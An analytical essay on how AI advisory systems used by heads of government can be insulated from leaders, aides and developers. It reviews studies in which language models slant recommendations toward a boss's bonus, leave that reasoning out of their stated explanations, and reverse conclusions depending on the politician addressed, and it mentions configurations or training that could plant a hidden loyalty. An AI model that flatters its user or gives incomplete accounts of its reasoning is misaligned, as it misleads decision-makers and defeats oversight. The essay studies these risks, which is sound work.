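# Institutional designs for insulating AI advisory systems from the leaders they advise

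## AI systems that advise heads of government, and what insulating them means

An AI advisory system is software that gives a decision-maker analysis, forecasts or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. Most of the systems now used near heads of government are large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are familiar examples. Officials use them to summarise files, compare options and try out arguments, work that civil servants, economists and intelligence analysts did before and mostly still do.

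A leader who receives advice usually also hires, promotes and dismisses the advisers, which gives them a reason to tell him what he would like to hear. States have responded by setting up offices that a leader cannot easily pressure, such as central banks whose governors serve fixed terms and statistics offices with legal guarantees. Insulation means arrangements like these, which stop a given party from altering an adviser's inputs, instructions, conclusions or audience to suit itself. "Leader" here means the head of government or ruler who receives the advice, whether elected or not. AI advisers raise the same problem in a new form, because a leader may be able to rewrite them as well as dismiss them.

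### What sits near the top of government today

The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system something close to a formal seat in government. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* reports the prime minister's statement that from January 2026 the National Artificial Intelligence System would be "an advisory member" of the Council of Ministers (the federal cabinet), the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. Its stated tasks are to support decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system has been deployed on federal boards since that January. The Ministerial Development Council, which reviews policies and legislation and makes recommendations to the cabinet,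 has since become the AI and Development Council, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*.

On this evidence, the Emirati system is advisory, and the announcement mentions no vote. It also omits the details on which insulation would depend: who writes the system's instructions, who may change them, and whether anyone keeps its analyses. The available descriptions, mostly the government's own, cover the system's role but not how much weight ministers give its output.

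Albania's Diella has a grander title but does much less. For now it gives public presentations and helps citizens use the state's online services, which it began doing as a chatbot. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a "minister" with a brief in public procurement, and Tirana Times (2025) reported his promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption". El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes Rama as denying that the government was handing over final decisions and saying that Diella's job was to process data quickly. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that, a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just drafted its technical specifications. In November 2026 the avatar presented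 a procurement reform by video message, and 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* called it "Minister Diella".

Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of Diella's legal status. Thirty-nine opposition deputies had asked the court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for the virtual minister. The court dismissed the request in October 2026 on the narrow grounds that the decrees lay down no general rule and that the deputies lacked standing to raise a dispute over powers. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that, in its published reasons, the court also found that Diella is an auxiliary tool without legal personality and that officials remain responsible for anything they do through AI.

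Sweden's case is probably more typical. Ulf Kristersson said while prime minister that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy, an informal use that required no decree. In *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, Tavares (2025) objected that consumer chatbots produce plausible text without a means of verifying it, and that European leaders who rely on them depend on American companies. Tavares, who runs a firm that sells AI analysis to governments, recommends purpose-built tools of that kind.

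Other leaders have described similar habits. AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss group that studies automated decision-making, reports in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* that Chancellor Friedrich Merz, in a speech, called an AI tool's suggestions on a pension bill astonishing, "even down to specific wording". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, chiefly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times.

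In the United States, the documented arrangement is below the level of the head of government. OpenAI offered the whole federal workforce access to ChatGPT for $1 a year, which Tavares cites as a case of a private company setting the terms on which a government works. An agreement like this does not bring AI into cabinet meetings, but it does mean that a briefing may have passed through a chatbot several times before a president or minister reads it, and that the reader may not know.

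None of these systems decides anything at the top of a state, so far as the public record goes. The worry is about advice.

### Honest, correct and neutral

Honest advice follows the evidence whether or not the leader likes it. One way to test for it is to hold the evidence fixed, change what the leader hopes is true, and see whether the answer changes. AlgorithmWatch tried something close to this in small-scale tests and found that addressing a politician from a different party sometimes reversed a model's conclusion about which policy the evidence supports. A model's tendency to favour what its user seems to want to hear over what the evidence supports is usually called sycophancy.

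An AI advisory system should take a leader's aims into account when it makes recommendations, but the leader's hopes should not affect the facts it reports. A finance minister who wants to reduce debt and one who wants to reduce unemployment should get the same figures but different recommendations.

An adviser who reads every available report and forecasts a short war has made an honest mistake if the war lasts for years, while a flatterer who forecasts a short war to please the ruler may turn out to be right. Observers can therefore learn very little from a single outcome about whether the advice was honest, which makes honesty hard to enforce.

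Honest advice is also different from neutral advice, which takes no side. If the evidence strongly suggests that a war will be long, a briefing paper that gives optimists and pessimists equal space is neutral but misleading. A cautious official, or a model trained to avoid offence, can mislead a leader in this way without flattering him.

### Four places where advice can bend

Suppose a ruler who is thinking of invading a neighbour asks his AI adviser whether the war will be short, and the best reading of the evidence gives a one in five chance of victory within three months.

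Bad data may distort an AI system's advice even when nobody has tampered with the model. For example, commanders might list half-strength units as full strength, and the security service might leave out reports that a neighbouring country is calling up reserves. The model processes this data correctly and puts the chance of success at three in five, so an engineer inspecting it would find no fault.

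Training sets a model's internal parameters, first from large quantities of text and then, usually, from examples or ratings of good answers. If raters score confident answers about the national army higher than gloomy ones, the model will tend to give confident answers. It may then be too optimistic even when it receives accurate reports from the front. This bias is spread across an enormous number of parameters rather than written as an instruction, and outsiders can find it only by asking the model many questions and comparing the answers.

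Configuration means the settings that determine how the adviser behaves: the model version, the standing instructions that accompany every question, the data sources and the access rights. An aide could add an instruction to assume that the enemy government will collapse within weeks of an attack, cut off the logistics database, or go back to an older version that gave a more agreeable answer. Any of these changes takes minutes and little expertise. Each is easy to see for anyone allowed to read the settings, though that may be only the aide.

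The last place insulation can fail is between the system's answer and its audience. Suppose the system estimates a one-in-five chance of victory by spring. The chief of staff could withhold that estimate, or ask the question twenty times in different words and forward only the one reply predicting victory. The leader could also read the honest estimate and keep it from the cabinet.

AlgorithmWatch describes a possible instance of this, though it says nobody can prove it. Observers inferred a formula from the American tariffs of April 2025, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbots' answers included warnings that it was extremely simplistic and risky. If officials did take the formula from a chatbot, the policy did not reflect those warnings.

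Protecting only one of these places leaves the others open. For example, even if engineers locked the configuration perfectly, the commanders would still fill in the returns.

### Three parties with a motive

The leader is the obvious party to guard against. He can order a change to the system's configuration, and people who fear him may slant the data they supply even if he neither orders nor intends it. He can also distort the advice unintentionally just by talking to the system. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

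The ministers, aides and security officials around a leader have their own reasons to interfere with an AI adviser, and their interference may harm the leader. They often control what goes into the system and who sees what comes out. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) gathered technology and regional experts to work through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan in which an AI adviser took part in the US National Security Council's deliberations. They concluded that the agency that develops and owns such a system could gain power over decisions, because the system would reflect its builders' assumptions, and that the agencies with the most money would probably build the best systems. If that agency were the Department of Defense, military views might carry more weight in a crisis. This is expert judgement from a single exercise,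 but an agency could gain this influence without anyone acting in bad faith.

The developer, the company or agency that trains and maintains the model, can also shape its behavior through training, which leaders and aides generally cannot inspect. In principle, it could build in a loyalty that ordinary use would never reveal.

Albania shows why the developer belongs on the list, though it does not show a developer distorting advice. A state agency, AKSHI, built and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Anti-corruption prosecutors accuse AKSHI's director and her deputy of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, in a case that is still under investigation. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* notes that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color found no indication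 that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. Still, Rama promised that Diella would clean up public contracts, and the heads of the agency that runs it are accused of rigging them. AKSHI is also an arm of the state, which makes it hard to separate from the entourage, so one body can be both developer and entourage.

### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Many older safeguards for advisers protect their jobs, for example by giving them fixed terms or allowing dismissal only for cause. An AI model has no job to protect. Rama presented this as an advantage, and El País quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and does not fear reprisals. But the people who maintain the technology do have friends and may well fear reprisals, so protection has to cover the system's configuration and whoever controls access to it.

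The Albanian ruling shows a legal side of the same gap. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), which draws on the Albanian news agency ATSH, quotes the court as holding that the constitutional rules on eligibility and incompatible offices do not apply to a computer program. For a human minister, those rules help to expose conflicts of interest.

An AI adviser is easy to replace without attracting much attention. According to AlgorithmWatch, Britain's in-house government assistant, Redbox, had over 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. A government that closed an office of human advisers with that reach would expect an argument about it. Although nothing about the Redbox decision was sinister,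 a leader who disliked a model's forecasts could present switching to another as a routine upgrade. Resetting a system attracts even less attention, since it can erase any record the system kept of earlier disagreements.

Because an AI adviser can be copied, a leader can ask many copies the same question, each with slightly different instructions, and keep the answer he prefers. An inspector with access to a copy can also ask it the same question hundreds of times, changing only the name of the person it serves, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

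A model also cannot resign in protest. When a senior official does so, people outside the leader's circle learn that something is wrong, even if they do not learn what. A model may refuse to answer, but only the user sees the refusal, and the user can switch to a different model.

### What is the rule, who notices, who can punish

A proposal to protect an AI adviser is of little use unless it states a rule specific enough that someone could break it. "Nobody may change the standing instructions without a written entry that the cabinet can read" is specific enough, but "The system shall be objective" is not. Judging by the published announcement, the Emirati arrangement has no such rule.

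A breach could go unnoticed even in countries with disclosure laws and a free press, such as Britain and Germany, where outsiders have seen very little of ministers' chatbot use. After *New Scientist* made a freedom-of-information request, Britain released seven of the questions that its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, but it then refused broader requests as "vexatious". When AlgorithmWatch asked for Wildberger's prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister, despite what he had told *Die Zeit*.

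The last and hardest question is who could punish a breach in a way that has consequences for the leader. Albania has prosecutors who could put the head of AKSHI under house arrest, and a court that could at least hear a challenge to the decrees behind Diella. Where the ruler appoints the prosecutors and can dismiss the judges, it is not obvious that anyone could punish a breach.

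## Whether machine advice bends toward the person it serves

Every design for insulating an AI adviser is based on the assumption that an unprotected one will drift toward what the leader wants to hear. If the drift were negligible, governments could trust the model's own judgement, but they would still have to worry about aides rewriting its instructions or supplying false data. The evidence so far, from company scenarios, consumer chats and a handful of tests on policy questions, suggests that the drift is real but uneven, and that some models barely show it.

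### A bonus and two changed sentences

The closest test of the premise comes from business. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight language models, each from a different developer, to advise a fictional maker of cleaning chemicals. The company's chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if annual operating income reached $9.8 million, and income was forecast to be very close to that target. The models recommended how much of a budget to spend, for example on a research programme costing $75,000 a quarter. Cutting the programme would raise that year's income but reduce later revenue.

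So and Imas changed two sentences in the standing instructions from trial to trial, telling the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an outside audit firm, and that it worked independently of the other two. The request also named whoever would receive the recommendation. The rest of the instructions stayed the same, including an order to judge objectively and consider long-term shareholder value. In half the trials, forecast income cleared the target by $40,000. In the other half it fell $30,000 short, so a cut could decide whether the chief executive got his bonus. So and Imas collected 5,757 trials, each a fresh conversation, and scored every recommendation from 0 (fund in full) to 100 (cut entirely).

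A company about to miss its target may have good reason to cut spending, whoever asks, so a larger cut in the shortfall trials does not prove loyalty. To account for this, So and Imas used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Models reporting to the chief executive cut 8.1 points more when his bonus was at risk than when it was safe, while models reporting to the auditor cut 4.3 points more. So and Imas attribute the 3.8-point difference, a little under $3,000 on a $75,000 budget, to the reporting relationship and call it loyalty capture. Models reporting to the board cut 3.5 points more in a shortfall, and the difference between the chief executive's models and the board's and auditor's models pooled was 4.2 points.

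These gaps are quite uncertain. So and Imas resampled their trials 10,000 times, and the gap with the auditor vanished or reversed in 6.5 percent of the resamples (p=0.065). The pooled gap did so in 2.7 percent (p=0.027). Both p-values are one-sided, meaning that they count only the chance of error in the predicted direction. The two-sided values are 0.129 and 0.055, neither of which meets the usual 0.05 standard, so the headline gap is suggestive when taken alone.

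Other parts of the experiment strengthen this finding. One of the budget requests was for equipment, which accounting rules keep out of operating income, so cutting it could not help the chief executive. The shortfall had no detectable effect on that request under any reporting line. In a follow-up with four of the models, So and Imas kept the chief executive as the boss and changed only who would receive the bonus. The shortfall raised cuts by 12.2 points when the money went to the boss and by 4.2 when it went to another executive. Spending $45,000 of the $75,000 research budget frees exactly the missing $30,000, and 30 of 320 recommendations to the chief executive were for that amount when his bonus was at risk, compared with none when it was safe. Under the auditor the count was 13 of 320, so some models were aiming for the target even when they did not report to the person who would profit.

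The written explanations might not have alerted a reader. In one trial, the model worked out in its reasoning text that ending the research programme would secure the bonus, then added that the bonus should not be the main driver of the decision. The recommendation sent to the chief executive mentioned neither point, citing instead the departure of the lead chemist and pressure on margins. So and Imas do not treat this as deliberate concealment, since a short summary leaves many things out, but the effect on the person reading the advice is the same.

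OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant effect when they reported to the chief executive. In the other five of the eight models, the shortfall raised cuts by between 9.5 and 18.8 points. But o4-mini did show an effect in the follow-up, where it cut 7.9 points more when the bonus belonged to its boss and no more when it belonged to a colleague. After pilot runs, So and Imas chose a panel that included both models they expected to respond and models they did not. The panel also omits the newest and strongest systems, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how many of today's models share the problem.

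A later experiment spelled out what the company would lose by cutting research. The gap between the two reporting lines widened to 7.8 points, mostly because models reporting to the auditor became more reluctant to cut, while those reporting to the chief executive hardly changed their recommendations. That figure excludes DeepSeek's R1, which So and Imas left out after seeing that it moved strongly the other way. With R1 included, the gap is 4.2 points.

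### Which instructions helped

So and Imas also tried to remove the effect by adding a sentence or two to the standing instructions. A warning that an external auditor would review the recommendation did not measurably help, and neither did a reminder to consider shareholders, employees and customers as well as the boss. Telling the model to state any conflicts of interest before answering lowered the shortfall effect by about a quarter across four models, but the margin of error included no improvement.

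One added instruction clearly reduced the shortfall effect, from 9.7 points to 1.9. In it, So and Imas described the $250,000 bonus as a conflict of interest that must not influence the recommendation. They gathered the comparison data in April and tested the instruction in July, so other explanations are possible, but the drop is large.

This is awkward for a government, because somebody has to know the particular conflict of interest and write it into the configuration. A bonus is recorded in a document, but a head of government may care about an election, a rival in his own party or a relative's company, and no memo lists these. The aide who would have to type "the president's re-election must not influence your answer" works for the president, who can have the sentence deleted. Placing the adviser under somebody else, as some laws do for human officials, might help, but So and Imas's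 results suggest that it would not be enough. Even the models that reported to the auditor reacted to the shortfall, and 41 percent of the explanations they wrote for him in those trials mentioned the chief executive's bonus.

### Why a suspicious leader still learns less

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a leader can only partly correct for an AI adviser's flattery by discounting it. The AI has more information than the person it advises about some fact that matters to his decision. Its objective combines accuracy with the person's welfare as he perceives it, which partly rewards telling him what he would like to believe. Its messages therefore tilt toward the belief he prefers and also respond less to the facts.

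A ruler who knows about the tilt can correct for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser adds 20 points to every estimate of the chance of a quick victory. A ruler who hears 40 percent can subtract 20 to get the honest figure. A weaker response to the facts is harder to correct. Suppose the adviser answers 45 percent when the evidence supports 20, and 50 percent when it supports 60, and its answers vary by several points each time somebody asks. A ruler who hears 48 percent may be certain that the adviser is flattering him, which protects him from false confidence, but he still can't tell whether the honest figure is 20 or 60.

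A ruler who underestimates the AI's incentive to accommodate him does worse. He mistakes its accommodating answers for information, and his political preferences begin to shape his beliefs about facts.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice, which implies that a leader who keeps other sources of information will also get better answers from the machine. The distortion matters most when a person's wishes and expectations differ. A ruler who wants a short war but suspects a long one is in more danger than a ruler who wants a short war and already expects it, because flattery can change his mind more. This result runs against the common worry that echo chambers are dangerous because they repeat people's existing opinions.

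They also show how to measure whether an AI responds to the facts when nobody can change the facts. An inspector cannot rerun a war under different conditions, but he can tell the model in some trials that the leader hopes for a short war and in others that the leader expects one. By varying the two separately, he can infer from the answers how closely the model follows the evidence.

These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not show how much weight any real system puts on pleasing its user. A rule against false statements would not remove the problem. In a simulation by MIT researchers, described by the trade publication PPC Land, a chatbot could report only true data but chose which data to include. Fewer simulated users spiralled into false beliefs under this restriction, but some still did. An AI adviser that never lied to a minister could still mislead him by choosing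 which reports to mention.

### Names, parties and ranks

AlgorithmWatch found the reversals using prompts that officials might write. In one, a policy analyst asks a model to answer two e-mails about AI regulation. The office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, says it favours strong rules and worries about market concentration. The office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, worries that sweeping rules would burden smaller firms. Both ask for an evidence-based answer that acknowledges uncertainty. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, rating its confidence "medium" each time.

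This example does not isolate the effect of a name, because each e-mail also states what the politician thinks, and the analyst asks the model to be "maximally helpful" to the recipient. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary*, however, reports that changing a detail such as a minister's name was sometimes enough to change the response. Some guidance for civil servants recommends including such details in prompts. In other AlgorithmWatch tests, similar changes made no difference, and in some cases the chatbot recognised that the prompt invited it to support a particular view.

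AlgorithmWatch also asked models to rate the same argument for nuclear power under different bylines. It scored 0.78 out of 1 when credited to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, but 0.58 when credited to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power, because the model rated it implausible that such a group would make the argument. A human reader might instead take an argument more seriously when it comes from someone who usually argues the other side. In a government, a model with this habit might play down especially valuable warnings, such as a hawkish general's advice against an invasion.

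The rank of the person offering an opinion can also matter. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small open models medical exam questions together with a wrong hint. When they attributed the hint to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell from roughly 60 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, depending on the model. The same hint from a first-year medical student barely lowered accuracy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. In one case the model correctly worked out the patient's condition and expected test results, then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted that reasoning.

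Those numbers are hard to apply to a president. A model has some reason to defer to a physician on a medical question, because the physician's opinion is evidence, but a president's opinion on the strength of a foreign army may be worth much less. The exam also required choosing one letter, with no way to express doubt. In experiments on pairs of language models, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that when two models were equally capable, labeling one as higher status was enough to make the other defer. But differences in capability mattered more, and the label had no effect when the weaker model received the higher status. These results offer some hope that a machine would not defer to rank alone when it knows more than the leader it serves, though the experiments only tested deference between machines.

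### Slanted advice that still helped

The strongest evidence against the premise comes from an experiment that measured what people did after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited about 1,500 American adults online and gave each ten out of 30 decisions, such as dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

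The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it, and its tone was flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people with opposing leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict this result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

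Their explanation is that the chatbot, although it flattered people, mentioned considerations they had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, participants who used it made smaller errors than those who decided alone. Some may also have discounted the flattery.

A third condition tested sycophancy by giving the chatbot an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The moderating effect disappeared, and participants' choices ended up about as far apart as those of people who had not used a chatbot. Participants who talked to this version felt more certain of their decisions than those who used the ordinary chatbot but improved less on the objective questions, which is a bad combination for a leader.

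Conlon and Schwardmann compared the chatbot with no advice, but a head of government's alternative is usually a staff of human advisers. Chatbots look worse when compared with people. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* reports a Stanford-led study in *Science* that found AI models affirmed users 50 percent more often than humans did in the same situations. The models sided with the user in 51 percent of cases where an online community had unanimously judged against the user. But a minister who contradicts the prime minister may lose his job, a risk that strangers online don't face.

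### From a chemicals company to a head of government

These experiments have clearer implications for a purchasing manager than for a prime minister. In So and Imas's scenario, the chief executive's bonus is clearly a private interest, and serving it harms the company. Private and public interests are rarely so easy to separate in politics. A prime minister who wants to postpone a tax rise until after an election may be thinking of his career, his voters or both, and an adviser who takes his timetable into account is not necessarily corrupt. A shift in recommendations is therefore weaker evidence of bias in a government than in a company. The reversals AlgorithmWatch found are more worrying, because the model was supposed to report what the evidence supported.

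A leader is also harder to anonymise than a participant in an online study. Years of speeches and interviews record his wishes, and many of them are probably in the model's training data. Removing his name from a prompt will not help much if the subject makes it obvious who is asking.

The most important difference between a leader and the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is probably control over the configuration. The participants took whichever chatbot they were given, while a leader's staff can write its standing instructions. The extra instruction in the third condition was mild and friendly, something an aide might add without bad intent, yet it canceled the moderating effect. A leader may want the truth and tell his staff to ask for it, in which case the ordinary version of the same chatbot might serve him reasonably well.

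Newer models may not solve the problem by themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy. They also found that people rated the more flattering version as less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies some reason not to make their models more flattering. But consumers' tastes are a poor guide to those of a ruler who chooses his own system, and nobody has tested whether officials buying a system for him would choose a frank one.

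The average tilt that So and Imas found is small enough for a leader to miss in any single briefing, but it would not average out over hundreds of briefings because it always points toward his interests. Before adopting a system, a government could look for the tilt with the check that So and Imas propose, which keeps the task the same, varies whether the boss's interests coincide with the organisation's, and measures how far the recommendation moves. The check requires only access to the model and a few thousand questions. An aide who ran it would also learn which cues produce the answer he wants, and So and Imas acknowledge that someone could use such cues to bias advice on purpose.

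## Why a ruler would protect honest advice, and when the promise holds

A ruler who learns that his AI adviser is biased in his favor can tell his staff to correct the bias, or he can leave it alone. His choice depends on how much he benefits from honest advice. Political economists have studied this question for rulers with human advisers, and much of their work also applies to AI advisers.

### What a frightened population hides

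People who fear a ruler hide their complaints, so the more he frightens them, the less he knows about how many want him gone. Wintrobe (1998) named this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. He argued that dictators cannot use force or money to find out whether their people truly worship them or only do so under orders. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. When Greek cities began sending him all their prizes for it, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

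*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) quotes Wintrobe's conclusion that the greater a dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid". It gives the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting support from a crowd that party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

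Gehlbach and colleagues accept that repression hides discontent, but they doubt that it always makes a ruler less secure, since the police who frighten people into silence can also stop a revolt. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, and both see the same public displays of support. The ruler decides whether to call out the security forces, which has drawbacks for him but guarantees his survival. The opposition then decides whether to challenge him, and it wins only if he is unpopular and did not call out the forces.

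In a very repressive state, nobody trusts the cheering and the ruler can easily send in the security forces, so he does, perhaps needlessly. In a mildly repressive one, the cheering is probably sincere and the opposition does not challenge him. In between, if people already had reason to think him unpopular, the ruler bets that the support is real, as Ceaușescu wrongly did, while the opposition bets that it is not. Gehlbach and colleagues therefore attribute much of the dilemma to the opposition's beliefs, since the cheering may persuade the ruler not to act but still fail to deter his opponents.

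An accurate private estimate of his popularity would help such a ruler save his forces for when he needed them. But his opponents would not see the estimate, and they would have little reason to believe it if he published it. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that he can persuade them with elections that are only partly rigged. In an invented example, the opposition thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he is popular and will hold back only if it is at least 80 percent sure. The ruler can arrange an election that he always wins when he is popular and steals a quarter of the time when he is not. A victory then leaves the opposition exactly 80 percent sure that he is popular, even though it knows he may have cheated.

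Other writers use "dictator's dilemma" for the problem that a ruler's own advisers hide information from him. Putkaradze (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, models a ruler who has a plan, such as one for grain production, and corrects course according to his advisers' reports. Putkaradze assumes that the advisers' lies can grow but never shrink, because the ruler would blame an adviser whose figures suddenly looked worse when he started telling the truth. In this model control works for a few months to a year and then decays over many years, while the ruler still thinks things are going reasonably well. Much of the result depends on the assumption about lies, and the system becomes more stable when advisers can quietly correct small errors. An AI adviser has no earlier reports to defend and can revise an estimate overnight, but the officials who supply its figures are in the same position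 as Putkaradze's advisers.

### Why a weak ruler picks a weaker adviser

Hiring abler advisers is risky for a ruler, because those who best understand his position are also the best placed to betray him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin make this argument in "Dictators and their Viziers" (2011), named for the chief ministers of the old Muslim courts. Gehlbach credits their paper, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

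The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a later version by Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. A ruler does not know whether he is vulnerable to a rival. He can choose a safe course or a risky one. The risky course is better for him if he is not vulnerable, but he loses power if he is. His adviser receives an imperfect signal of the danger. If the signal is bad, the adviser can report it and collect his wage, or he can say that all is well and hope that the rival wins and rewards him. If he lies and the ruler survives anyway, the ruler punishes him.

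Suppose an adviser's wage is worth 1 to him, the punishment for lying is a loss of 4, and the ruler is vulnerable half the time. An adviser whose signals are right 60 percent of the time can't be confident that a bad signal means the ruler is in danger, so he will lie only if a rival offers a reward above about 4.3. An adviser who is right 90 percent of the time will lie for anything above about 1.6. The ruler doesn't know what the rival is offering, so he runs a greater risk of being lied to by the more accurate adviser.

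How much that risk matters depends on what the ruler stands to lose. A ruler who can expect a quiet retirement may accept it, while one who expects his successor to execute him will prefer a less able but safer adviser. Repression raises the stakes. A ruler with a record of killing his opponents is dangerous to leave alive, so whoever overthrows him has more reason to kill him. A repressive ruler therefore chooses less able advisers, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble" and think it helps explain Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though they describe the evidence about how Putin reached that decision as anecdotal.

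In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the 2011 work a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for forecasts. The theory also has historical exceptions, such as Franco, who brought competent reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, although Egorov and Sonin point out that repression had fallen sharply by then.

Gehlbach describes unfinished work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja in which the adviser himself may try to seize power. On this account, the rulers who most need good advice are the least able to keep a good adviser. Idi Amin, their archetype of the bumbling dictator, had no regular right-hand man during his eight years in power in Uganda. Stalin had Molotov, who was neither too dull nor too brilliant. Kemal Atatürk could keep a deputy as able as İsmet İnönü because he was exceptionally able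 himself.

### Whether a machine escapes the trade-off

An AI adviser seems to free a ruler from choosing between competence and loyalty. In Egorov and Sonin's model, advisers lie because a rival can reward them, but a rival has nothing to offer a language model. Without a reward, an adviser gains nothing by lying, however accurate its signals are, so even a ruler who greatly fears betrayal could use the best system available. The software also cannot become president itself. In Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be in light of career options elsewhere, and an AI system has none.

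A rival could still bribe the engineer who maintains the configuration, who might need to change only a sentence or two. The ruler therefore faces the same choice with his technical staff that he faced with his viziers. A brilliant engineer can bias the adviser without leaving obvious traces, while a mediocre one may not keep it running properly. Egorov and Sonin observe that relying on someone else's private information amounts to sharing power with that person. This applies to whoever controls the system as much as it did to the vizier.

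*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a different worry, that autocracies cannot threaten or punish autonomous AI agents and that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense. But in Egorov and Sonin's model, punishment matters only because it offsets the reward a rival offers, so a ruler does not need to be able to punish an adviser that has nothing to gain from his fall. The worry becomes serious if a system acquires aims that his fall would serve, and it applies more to AI agents that act for the state than to a system that only answers questions.

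### The case for tying one's own hands

Even if an AI adviser gives a ruler competent and loyal advice, he can undermine it by having his staff rewrite whatever displeases him. The argument for insulating the adviser even from him is that he benefits from hearing the truth in general but will be tempted to suppress it in particular cases, so he does better to give up the power to interfere before those cases arise.

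Some rulers tolerate unwelcome truths because ignorance would hurt them. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) describes research showing that dictatorships with more oil allow less media freedom, a pattern not found in democracies. A dictator without oil needs his officials to perform well, and a freer press helps him see whether they do. A dictator with plenty of oil can stay in power without knowing. Some rulers therefore gain more from the truth than others, and a ruler like Nero may prefer winning prizes to hearing it.

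Accurate information can also hurt the ruler who has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that, in some conflicts, a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off than having no AI. If an adviser announces the army's condition whenever the army is strong, a hostile neighbour will soon read silence as weakness, and may attack when it otherwise would not have. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing informative, but without that commitment the neighbour won't believe that its silence is uninformative. This gives a ruler a reason to restrict who hears the advice, or sometimes to go without it, but not to make the adviser say something false.

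Rulers are tempted to suppress particular truths, but what looks like temptation may be reasonable suspicion. A president is surrounded by people from rival factions, some of whom would gain if he failed, and he probably reached office by trusting his own judgement when others doubted it, so he has reason to read dissent as sabotage. An AI adviser may deserve the same suspicion if another ministry built it. A rule that stopped him from changing its instructions would also stop him from removing a slant that a rival had put there. A rule that let him make changes, but only openly and with stated reasons, would partly meet this objection.

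In Egorov and Sonin's model, a disloyal adviser betrays the ruler by telling him that he is safe, never by raising a false alarm. Real factions do raise false alarms, for instance to protect a budget, but a ruler who looks for traitors only among the people who bring bad news will miss those who falsely reassure him.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, which holds that a ruler tempted to interfere with advice will give up the power to do so. A ruler's promise not to punish frankness gives human advisers the courage to speak, but a language model needs no courage. With a model, the people who need reassurance are the commanders and statisticians who supply its data, and the ministers who must decide whether to believe its answers.

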